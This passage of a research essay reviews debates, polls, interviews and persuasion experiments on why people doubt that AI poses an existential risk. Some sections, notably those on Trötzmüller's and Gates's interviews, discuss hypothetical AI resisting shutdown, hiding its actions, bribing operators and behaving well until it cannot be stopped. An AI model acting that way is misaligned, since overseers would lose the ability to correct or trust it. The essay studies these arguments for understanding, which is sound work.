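| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all, and raised his or her estimate.

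The most obvious explanation is that the arguments were new to only some people. The groups started with similar estimates, so the experts' estimates had as much room to rise as everyone else's. Kestin and Soares suggested that the experts may have responded to the counterarguments, such as the one about human writing. That is possible, but only two experts changed their estimates, which is too few to support an explanation.

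The pattern may also have arisen because Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known before it. People whose opinions had just changed might have underestimated what they had known, and people who had heard nothing surprising might have overestimated it. Asking before the event would have ruled this out.

The people in the Harvard audience who knew a great deal were the closest to informed lay skeptics, and three-quarters of them didn't change their estimates. But many of them weren't skeptics, since the average estimate in every group was already around 50%. Kestin and Soares did not report separately on people who knew the arguments well and doubted them. They found that a person's first estimate didn't significantly predict whether it would change, which is some reason to think that the doubters were about as open to persuasion as the believers.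 With 89 people, though, they could easily have missed a difference.

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, and those whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares took this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. Confidence would also rise if an hour with a fluent speaker made people feel they understood the subject better than they did.

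The missing answers matter less here than in the two debates, because the 40 people who answered only the first survey would have had to lower their estimates by an average of about 14 points to cancel out the rise among the 89. Politeness is harder to rule out. After an hour-long talk on why everyone may die, people might feel that they ought to give a higher number. The survey was anonymous, but Kestin and Soares accepted that this pressure may have affected the answers.

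### Why the side that starts behind often gains

Hanson wrote that the Jane Street vote was probably weak evidence about him, since contrarians usually "win" such debates, and he mentioned an earlier debate against Caplan. Caplan led that one by 42 votes to 10 beforehand and by 25 to 20 afterward. Hanson still had fewer votes, but he won by the usual rule, which rewards the side that gains more. At least ten of his final votes came from people who hadn't voted for him at first, so unlike at Jane Street, he must have won some people over, whether they had sided with Caplan or hadn't voted the first time.

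A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* suggested that contrarians gain because most people have never heard a proper argument for the unpopular side. People who already know the popular arguments learn nothing from hearing them again. One reader of von Wendt's essay gives an example from the Munk Debate. He thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points, but he already knew those points and agreed with them, which was mostly why he moved towards Bengio.

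The side that starts behind can also gain support even if nobody says anything persuasive. Suppose that one person in ten on each side switches for reasons unrelated to the arguments, such as being unsure, misreading the question or wanting a change. A motion that starts with 67% support loses 6.7 points and gains 3.3, ending at 63.6%, which rounds to the 64% that the Munk organisers reported. This switching alone could therefore explain the skeptics' victory in Toronto. It explains Caplan's losses less easily, because about two people in five on each side would have had to switch. It has almost no effect in an evenly divided room like the one at Jane Street.

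The Harvard result doesn't fit Hanson's rule. The audience mostly agreed with Soares beforehand and moved further in his direction. On the question about risk, the average began near the middle of the scale, so random switching would have moved roughly as many people down as up. Almost five times as many moved up as down. But Soares had no opponent who was trying to win, because Kestin asked him the other side's questions and didn't contest his answers.

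On another question, 93% of the audience already agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Soares could have added at most seven points, so the three-point rise is weak evidence of how persuasive he was. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%.

The result of an earlier debate about AI differed depending on who voted. Intelligence Squared US held it in New York in 2016 on the motion "Don't Trust The Promises of Artificial Intelligence". Lanier, who had argued with Yudkowsky on video eight years before, spoke for the motion and again compared belief in AI to a religion. VICE reported that support in the hall rose from 30% to 59%, while opposition fell from 41% to 30% and the undecided fell from 29% to 11%. The reporter was one of those who changed sides. Online, however,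 57 people voted for the motion and 87 voted against it.

Much of the swing in the hall could have come from undecided voters, who made up more than a quarter of the audience and were quite unlike the informed lay skeptics. One of them told the reporter that she didn't know much about the subject. The motion was also about whether AI would deliver what its enthusiasts promised, so someone who feared superintelligence and someone who thought it was nonsense could both have voted for the motion.

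All these audiences chose to attend. The Harvard talk was about a book with an alarming title, and the audience's median estimate beforehand was ten times what AI researchers had given on a similar question in a 2023 survey. Part of the gap may be because the Harvard audience was told to assume that nobody would stop the companies, while the researchers were not. Someone who had read about the early case years ago and decided it was silly would have had little reason to come. A talk could therefore change the minds of most people who attend without reaching those who most need persuading or showing how they would respond.

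None of the organisers had a control group, so it isn't clear how much of the six-point rise at Harvard came from Soares's arguments. They also didn't ask people why they voted as they did. A person who voted against the Munk motion both times might have kept the same objection, or given it up during Tegmark's speech and adopted a better one from LeCun.

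## Surveys and interviews that asked doubters for their reasons

Several researchers have asked people why they doubt that AI is an existential threat. They questioned the American public, skeptics who knew the arguments well, and people who build AI.

### Americans who rejected the CAIS statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI scientists and executives. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers to society, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled Americans about the statement and found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

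For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 new people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to explain their answers briefly. It then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, with some comments fitting more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share | A typical comment, paraphrased |
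|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Climate change will kill us much sooner |
| AI would not cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments using AI on their own people are a bigger danger |
| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% | It only does what people program it to do |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | We dwell on the gloom and forget the advantages |
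| AI is not capable of it | 5% | It has no emotions, so it has no reason to take over |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | These people watch too many films |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | It couldn't do that without a physical presence |

These reasons are very different from those in the skeptics' essays. Neither the complexity of the brain nor the direction of evolution came up often enough as an objection to become a theme, and only about ten people mentioned science fiction.

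The most common reason may stem partly from the statement's wording, which combines a claim about AI with a comparison to pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but less dangerous than nuclear war might agree with the claim and reject the comparison, but can give only one answer. Many comments fit this description, including one that read, in full, "It's not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities pointed out that "alongside" is also ambiguous. Some people may take it to mean that AI is equally important, and others that it merely belongs on the same list, so two people with identical beliefs about AI could give opposite answers.

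The comparison can't be the whole explanation, because many people brought up climate change, which isn't in the statement. AI also seldom comes to mind when people name risks themselves. A 2024 Rethink Priorities survey report cites another organisation's finding that only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI in answer to an open question. Pollsters could measure the effect of the comparison by leaving it out for a random half of respondents.

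Among people below the median age of 30, 43.3% said that other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of those above it. Rethink Priorities thought this made sense because many of the comments were about climate change and social causes. But it found the gap while looking through several demographic comparisons, and wanted a larger study to confirm it.

Respondents who said AI was not yet a threat often treated this as settling the question. One remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. The survey did not give respondents Nesov's reply to Aaronson, that the work has to begin early because AI may not be far away. The 21.6% figure therefore measures how common the objection is, not how many would have kept it after hearing that reply.

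One person who believed people would stay in control admitted to not fully understanding AI, but didn't see why someone couldn't just shut off the computer running it. Rethink Priorities warned that people's stated reasons may be after-the-fact justifications, and that someone with several reasons can give one up and still disagree.

### Skeptics within effective altruism

Few of those Americans are likely to have studied the argument, but the skeptics Lukas Trötzmüller interviewed in 2022 had. They belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. AI risk had become one of the movement's main causes, so they heard about it often, from people they mostly trusted.

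For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022), Trötzmüller advertised in effective altruism's online groups for people who thought concern about AI safety was overblown, and interviewed 22 of them. Ninety percent had spent at least ten hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety, and 40% had spent at least a hundred. Just over half did no professional work with AI. They are the closest match to informed lay skeptics among the groups that researchers have asked for reasons.

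To take part, people had to doubt that AI could plausibly cause human extinction or believe that the movement paid too much attention to the problem. Many held only the second view. Trötzmüller had hoped to report how many held each view, but people moved between the two questions so much that he couldn't separate them. He also didn't count how often each argument came up, so his interviews show which objections informed people raised but not which are common.

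Many of the objections concerned the first two premises of the early case, that people could build a machine as capable as themselves and that it could then quickly become far more capable. A translator said that people had been predicting the end of translation for decades and that machines still made mistakes that people had to fix. Some interviewees thought engineers would first have to understand the brain. Others pointed to the physical limits of silicon chips and the power they consume.

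One person argued at length that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would require an ingredient nobody had yet identified. GPT-3, the most famous language model of the time, had learned statistical patterns. This person thought such learning was necessary for AGI but not sufficient, so progress in it was no evidence that anyone was closer to finding the missing ingredient. In their view, someone worried about AI in 2022 was in much the same position as someone who had worried when the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997.

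The argument is logically sound, since a system can improve at one part of a task without becoming able to do the rest. But it doesn't help predict what existing methods will be unable to do, and interviewees who tried were often wrong. One who worked in medicine said that AI would never be able to communicate well with people or give a reasonable answer to a complicated question such as when AGI will arrive. Within a year, publicly available chatbots were discussing that question with users.

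Other interviewees accepted that a very intelligent machine might exist but doubted that it would have much power. One compared the world to the weather, which nobody can forecast far ahead, however good the model. Another said that people are powerful because millions of them cooperate, so a single machine could not defeat a civilisation with ten thousand years of experience. Cegłowski and Chollet had made similar arguments. The argument from cooperation is weaker against many copies of a machine, which could cooperate too.

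Trötzmüller wanted to understand people rather than persuade them, but he sometimes offered a counterargument to find out more. The replies are the closest thing in these studies to evidence about which objections persist after being answered. An interviewee who said that an AI would need human agents agreed that it could hire them over the internet, but thought someone would find out. The reply to the suggestion that it could make money on the stock market was that this would take years, and that someone would notice and switch it off. Other replies were that an AI couldn't bribe its operator because there would be several operators, and that if someone deleted its safeguards, other people would realise in time.

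In each case the interviewee kept the conclusion by assuming that other people would notice what the machine was doing. This assumption has some basis, because large plans leave traces and many people look for fraud. But it makes the case for safety depend entirely on the machine being slow or bad at hiding its actions. Trötzmüller doesn't report giving any interviewee the advocates' answer, that such a machine would behave well until nobody could stop it, so it's unclear whether they would have kept the assumption after hearing it.

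The most technical reply concerned the off switch. The interviewee agreed that an AI might carry out a plan with several steps but denied that one of those steps could be avoiding shutdown. Machine learning systems learn from examples or simulated play, the interviewee argued, so if the designers discard the runs in which someone turns the system off, it never loses points for being off and has no reason to avoid it. This is a better objection than "just switch it off" because it addresses the step in Omohundro's argument where the machine acquires a reason to avoid shutdown. The objection works for a system that knows only what its training has rewarded, but a system that can reason about unfamiliar situations could work out that it won't finish a task if someone turns it off, even if this has never happened to it.

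Some doubters objected only to the forecast of when AGI would arrive. One interviewee accepted the argument about danger but was sure that AGI was more than 50 years away, and wanted to spend less on AI risk than on the risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. When Trötzmüller asked about AGI in 20 years, the interviewee said that people should then invest a lot of effort, even if it was unlikely to succeed.

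### Complaints about how advocates made the case

Trötzmüller's interviewees also objected to how people presented the argument. One complained that everything came as analogies, such as the paperclip-making machine, and was tired of Yudkowsky's short stories. This person wanted to see the technical problems that researchers were trying to solve, or an admission that they hadn't got that far. Others asked for examples of AI systems that had already gone wrong, or complained that the probabilities people quoted were only someone's beliefs.

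Some doubters distrusted the people making the case. They thought most of the arguments originated with a few writers, especially Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and that outsiders didn't seem to reach the same conclusions independently. One said the community looked like a cult around Yudkowsky. Another found it suspicious that AI researchers were asking a charitable movement for money to do AI research. One interviewee had never heard anyone explain why, if the danger was so great, nobody was talking about a total ban on developing AI.

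Several of these complaints were fair. Early advocates did rely on thought experiments, but more careful accounts were available, including Carlsmith's report and Bostrom's book. A commenter on the interviews thought that people shared these too rarely, but admitted that a skeptic is unlikely to read a report of more than a hundred pages. Another commenter, a former skeptic, had found the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence unconvincing, though without disagreeing with them, because they weren't expressed in the vocabulary of machine learning. Most of the people this commenter knew with expertise in the field weren't worried, which had seemed to settle the question.

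Trötzmüller concluded that people wanted better communication. His interviews show that people were dissatisfied, but not that a better presentation would have persuaded them. Some of the complaints were about substance. Several people wanted evidence that safety research works, which a clearer explanation of why AI is dangerous would not give them. Aaronson had raised the same question in 2008 without getting an answer.

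### Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers

The former skeptic had inferred from the experts' calm that the danger was small, but many of the experts had never considered the argument. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Almost all were chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Although 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people actually want.

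Gates presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to translate all of this into the mathematical target a machine optimises. The second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them. These arguments correspond closely to the third and fourth premises of the early case.

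Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid and 58 called it invalid at some point in the conversation, so at least 18 said both. The second argument also divided the group fairly evenly. About three-quarters of the researchers thought AGI would arrive eventually, but only about a third of those expected it within 50 years.

The researchers who rejected the first argument commonly said that engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work or catch mistakes in testing. Some said that alignment didn't have to be perfect, or that nobody would give a machine such a badly designed target. Others noted that employees and politicians don't always do what they are supposed to either, and society copes. Against the second argument, they mostly said that designers would avoid creating the incentive, or that people or other AIs would be watching. Seventeen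 people were more worried about human misuse of AI, and eleven thought other large dangers were worse.

In most of these objections, the objectors accept that things could go wrong but expect someone to fix them, as Trötzmüller's interviewees did. The objections carry some weight because they come from people who do this kind of engineering. The comparison with human misconduct is weaker, since society copes with dishonest employees partly because none of them is much more capable than everyone else combined.

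Gates wrote to the researchers again five or six months later, and 82 of the 86 contacted replied. Fifty-one percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures suggest that some of the researchers' doubts were not very firmly held. In the interviews, nine of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen also gave a date for it. In the four cases Gates's team checked, the date came later in the conversation.

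The 51% who reported a lasting effect may include researchers who left the conversation more certain that the arguments were wrong. The same person conducted the interviews and asked about lasting effects, which may have encouraged polite answers, and there was no control group. Gates also adapted the interviews to the people in them. For example, people who seemed frustrated were less likely to be asked whether they had changed their minds, so the 24 out of 58 who said yes are probably not typical. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked the sorting systematically.

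### Field's survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) based a questionnaire on Gates's interviews. He used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts and rewrote them as nine statements. He then emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading conference, and 111 took part. He defined AGI for them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

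The table gives the share of all participants who agreed with each statement, followed by each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 57% | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
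| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
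| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstate them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone can think the loudest warnings are exaggerated and still want people to work on the problem, as Hanson did at Jane Street.

The safety researchers and the others gave similar answers about whether advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, but they differed much more on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. An expert can therefore come close to accepting instrumental convergence and remain calm, because they expect people to be able to deal with the result. Trötzmüller's interviewees gave the same kind of answer when he pressed them.

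Field found two clusters of answers. In the first, which he called "AI as a controllable tool", respondents tended to agree that AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", respondents expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should be concerned.

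Field identified the clusters by looking at which answers correlated with one another, and he drew his map from the statements with the strongest correlations. The correlations show that the beliefs tend to go together, but not that experts divide into two camps, since most experts could be somewhere in the middle. Believing that AI is easy to turn off is also a reason to believe that its dangers are overstated, so it's unsurprising that people who hold the first belief hold the second.

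### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Field also asked his participants how well they knew several terms from AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, compared with 47% for the alignment problem, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Field writes in his abstract that 21% had heard of it, but that figure is too low because some of the others had heard the name or knew a little about it.

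People who knew the terms tended to be more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggested that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

But the causation could run the other way. Someone who finds the early case plausible has a reason to read more and will pick up its vocabulary, while someone who finds it silly will stop after one article. A survey taken at one moment would give the same results whichever came first. The safety researchers are an obvious example, since they chose the subject as a career. Field recruited most of them from the fellowship that funded his study.

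However, there were probably only seven safety researchers, since all of their averages are multiples of one-seventh. Their average of 1.29 on the statement about turning AIs off means that none of them agreed with it. About 26 participants were familiar with scalable oversight, and about four of those agreed. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26, leaving them out would raise the share who agreed from 15% to about 21%. This is still well below 41%, so the safety researchers don't account for the whole gap. People who find the case plausible but don't work on AI safety may account for more of it.

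Some of Field's other results also count against his explanation. Most participants didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge, so many of them had the idea without knowing its name. The correlation between familiarity with the term and agreement that risks are overstated was also weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

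Gates's interviews are more informative on this point, because everyone in them heard the argument. Of the interviewees who had never heard of AI alignment, thirty, or slightly more than half, called the first argument valid, compared with roughly 60% of those who had heard of it. Unfamiliarity may well explain why many of these thirty weren't already concerned. But it can't fully explain why almost as many newcomers didn't accept the argument after hearing it. Nor can it explain the doubts of the 40% of Trötzmüller's skeptics who had spent at least a hundred hours on the subject.

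*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay by someone worried about AI, suggests that most machine learning researchers have no definite belief that AI will go well or that AGI is far away. On this view, they assume that things will work out and see no need to change anything until there is overwhelming evidence otherwise. This fits the researchers who told Gates that engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work. Someone who assumes this could learn every term in Field's questionnaire without becoming more concerned. The essay is one advocate's impression, though, and a researcher could answer that new technologies have usually turned out to be manageable.

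### Field's reading test

An experiment can separate these explanations, because the researcher decides who reads what. Field included a small one, in which he randomly gave each participant one of four short texts and asked about the nine statements before and after. Three were warnings. The first, by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, summarised the alignment problem. The second, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, was mostly about the dangers of other technologies. The third, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was a vivid account of the near future. The control text was a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

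Participants liked Russell's text best. After reading, they were slightly less likely to say the risks are overstated and slightly more likely to say researchers should be concerned, but these changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Field also found no significant difference between the texts.

He took this as a sign that the two clusters are robust worldviews and that people may be defensive about them, which would make the experts' objections hard to change. The test was too small to show this. Only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading, leaving about 22 for each text. If the correlation between people's answers before and after was 0.7, a warning would have had to move its readers about 0.8 of a point further on the five-point scale than the control text did to have a good chance of being detected. That would be a large shift after less than five minutes of reading.

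The test also provides little support for the idea that unfamiliarity causes low concern. If it did, reading about the problem should have made people more concerned, though a short excerpt can't make anyone familiar with a field. One participant, apparently responding to Aschenbrenner's text, objected that it extrapolated trends as Kurzweil had with Moore's law. The participant rejected a new argument because it resembled an old one, much as Horgan had in 2008.

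### How the question affects the answer

Researchers gathered reasons on a much larger scale in two more recent studies. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Their central question was what one thing most worried respondents about AI, and 3,718 answered it in their own words. About 11% mentioned malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Only 3% mentioned existential risk.

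O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative dangers. Existential risk is indeed not most researchers' main worry, but people asked for one worry have to leave out all the others. In surveys by the research group AI Impacts, as Field noted, roughly 40% of researchers gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These results are compatible because someone can think there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster later and still worry most about fraud happening now. The Americans who said that other priorities mattered more may have felt the same way.

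The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam described reading thousands of them and categorizing them by hand after software proved unhelpful. She noted that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI, which the team made a separate category with 4% of answers. The team also used smaller categories for advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety and the loss of human agency. Together with existential risk, these categories come to at most 12%, so a different coder could reasonably have reported any figure between 3% and 12%.

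Of the researchers who considered AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who didn't were more likely to worry about hype (10%, compared with 2%). This is what one would expect if people who doubt the argument's first premise have no reason to think about the rest. O'Donovan and colleagues also warned against blaming public mistrust of a technology on ignorance, which social scientists have found to be a poor explanation. The same applies to advocates who blame AI researchers' doubts on ignorance of AI safety.

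Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, technologists and other public figures. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and grouped the reasoning behind each side.

The optimists' most common argument, made by ten podcast guests, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Eight said the real danger is people misusing AI. Five made Pinker's argument that AI lacks the drives evolution gave people, and five thought other catastrophes were more likely or more urgent. Two blamed science fiction and culture for the fear. "Other priorities", the most common reason among Americans who rejected the CAIS statement, was only half as common here as doubt about timing. The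 guests knew more about the subject than those Americans did, and nobody had asked them to compare AI with nuclear war.

Koçak and colleagues also compared optimists with pessimists to find where their arguments conflicted. About 40% of the underlying conflicts were about what causes what, such as whether a machine's goals can be engineered, and 26% were about forecasts. Only 19% were about present facts and 11% about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both considered human extinction unacceptable but disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

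Disagreements of this kind should be easier to settle than disagreements about values, because evidence about how AI behaves can bear on them. But Koçak and colleagues compared guests who had mostly never argued with each other, and they acknowledged that a real conversation might have removed some of the conflicts and uncovered others.

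## Experiments that tested arguments and messages

Interviews can collect people's reasons for doubt but don't show which arguments would change their minds. To find out, researchers have given people texts, headlines or videos about AI risk and measured their views afterwards. Nearly all participants were members of the general public, and the tests date from December 2022 or later, so few participants are likely to have been informed lay skeptics.

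The researchers measured three outcomes: how likely people think a catastrophe is (belief), how much they think AI matters compared with other problems (priority), and what they do about it, such as signing a petition (action). Someone can change on one of these without changing on the other two.

### The AI Impacts poll

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts wrote up ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, and wondered whether the ones it found weak would also fail to persuade the public. It polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 of them in the main round, and described the poll in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. AI Impacts called the poll small and scrappy, and did not check the data carefully for errors.

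Each person first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the risk again. Ten were real arguments, and the eleventh was a control. AI Impacts also introduced the control as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

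At first, AI Impacts printed a few counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people who saw them lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve didn't change them. Those who lowered their estimates often still described the argument as fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. The table gives a counterargument from AI Impacts' wiki for each real argument, and shows roughly how well each text raised estimates in the poll.

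| Text | Main claim | A counterargument | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI could let some people impose a future that others would find catastrophic | So could anything else that gives people power | High |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up and spread other dangerous technologies | People may never use them | High |
| Loss of control through speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices | AI may speed up human decisions too | High |
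| Second species | People dominate animals through superior abilities, and AI will have abilities superior to ours | Elephants are smarter than beetles but don't dominate them | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | People will build very capable AIs whose goals conflict with human values | The same reasoning seems to apply to companies | Middle |
| Loss of control through inferiority | People will hand their decisions to AIs that make them better | Superior software hasn't disempowered its users so far | Middle |
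| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AIs work inside, so powerful ones could go badly wrong | People have long used living things they didn't understand | Low |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that harms everyone | AI could affect competition either way | Low |
| Large impacts | Large effects bring large risks | Electricity has large effects too | Low |
| Music (control) | AI may contribute a great deal to music | | Low |
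| Expert opinion | Experts give extinction a substantial probability | Nobody has shown skill at forecasting such events | Lowest |

The fall among people who saw counterarguments is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 28 people who moved had been equally likely to move up or down, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about once in eighty tries. It is less certain that the counterarguments caused the fall, because AI Impacts compared one round with another instead of randomly choosing who would see them.

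If the counterarguments did lower the estimates, they didn't need to be very good. One reader of the list found them consistently bad and suggested stronger ones, such as that language models already understand human motives well because they learn from human writing. People may have found the counterarguments convincing anyway, or may have taken them as a sign that the argument was disputed. They also read the counterarguments last, with no reply. A commenter proposed adding a reply to each one to see whether the estimates would recover. The poll suggests only that objections lower the estimates of people who see no reply to them.

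This affects how to judge the other experiments, because most gave people only one side. An informed lay skeptic has usually heard both. Caplan, for example, had read both Yudkowsky's arguments and Hanson's replies. A test with a one-sided text measures a first impression, which may disappear once the person hears a reasonable objection.

In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. For the ten real arguments, the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. The average estimate was 24% and the median 11%, so most people already gave a higher probability than Carlsmith's original 5%. If 100 of the 500 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so it is uncertain whether the arguments worked at all.

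The ranking of the arguments is even weaker evidence. With 500 people and eleven texts, about 45 read each text, and only about 16 of them would have changed their estimates, so two or three people could move an argument several places. But AI Impacts noticed that the three most successful arguments were all about ordinary human processes getting out of control. The arguments about machines as a new kind of agent, which are closest to the early case, ranked lower. One possible explanation is that readers don't need a theory of machine goals to believe that powerful people might do terrible things.

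The appeal to expert opinion did worst, which surprised AI Impacts because people so often use it to justify concern about AI. A commenter offered a good explanation. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction, but most participants had started higher, so someone who began at 30% had a reason to lower their estimate. If this is right, participants found the experts persuasive, and the same text might raise the estimate of a skeptic who started at 0.1%.

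### What the music text showed

All eleven texts scored between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how compelling they were, and the text about music came third. It should have come last if people were judging how well each text supported the claim that AI threatens humanity. They may have been judging whether AI would contribute to music, which is easy to believe, or they may not have been reading closely. Either way, a high rating doesn't show that an argument made anyone think AI was more dangerous.

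Without an irrelevant text as a control, AI Impacts might have reported that one of its real arguments was the third most compelling and recommended it to campaigners. A claim that a particular argument works best needs evidence that the argument beats an irrelevant text by more than chance would explain.

The changes in people's estimates make more sense than the ratings, because the music text ranked third from the bottom, though two of the real arguments still did worse. To find how much of the average 1.3-point rise came from the real arguments, AI Impacts would also have to subtract the change among readers of the music text.

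Some of the changes were probably not changes of mind. AI Impacts had some people type a number, some move a slider and some choose a button for a range such as 5–25%. Answers changed much more, in both directions, among people who used the slider. Someone who sets it at 31% and can't remember the exact position may set it at 28% or 35% the second time without having changed their mind. These slips mostly cancel out in the average, but they increase the number of people who seem to have been persuaded or put off. They may not cancel out near the ends of the scale, since someone who first chose 0% can only slip upwards.

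Buttons avoid this problem but can exaggerate small changes. AI Impacts gave each range a single value, roughly its geometric mean, so 1–5% counted as about 2% and 5–25% as about 11%. A person whose estimate rose from 4.9% to 5.1% would seem to have gone up by nine points. The buttons also produced much lower starting estimates than the other methods, possibly because the options "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

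Some individual answers were hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%, and explained that most people expect AI to be good for future technology.

### Other tests of belief

Other researchers have reported larger effects. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, described a study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks. In December 2022, Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, split them into ten groups of 50, and had each group watch a video or read an article. The items included a CNN report about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a 500-word explanation from Vox. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after seeing the item. The average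 estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

This is about five times the rise that AI Impacts found, and close to the six-point rise that Kestin and Soares found after the Harvard talk. But Georgiadis had no control group, and people who have just watched a warning about extinction can easily guess which answer the researcher wants. She also didn't test how long the effect lasted. Otto noted that in earlier research about half of such effects had persisted, which would leave a rise of three or four points.

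Georgiadis also asked people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. She counted people as more aware if they ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time, and 40% did. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction may name AI because it is fresh in their memory. For both questions, she counted a fall as no effect. By that rule, AI Impacts could have reported that its arguments raised awareness in 20% of people and ignored the 15% whose estimates fell. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto later called the list question a rough measure and said some participants didn't take it seriously or contradicted themselves.

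In April 2023, the group repeated the study with 350 Americans and seven new items (Existential Risk Observatory, *AI x-risk in the news*). The study again had no control group and measured only short-term effects. Average estimates rose in every group of 50. The largest rise, 11 points, followed an article by Yudkowsky in Time magazine, so at least some of the public responded well to the main advocate of the early case. The smallest rises, about 4 points each, followed a Fox News article and a Time article co-written by Yampolskiy.

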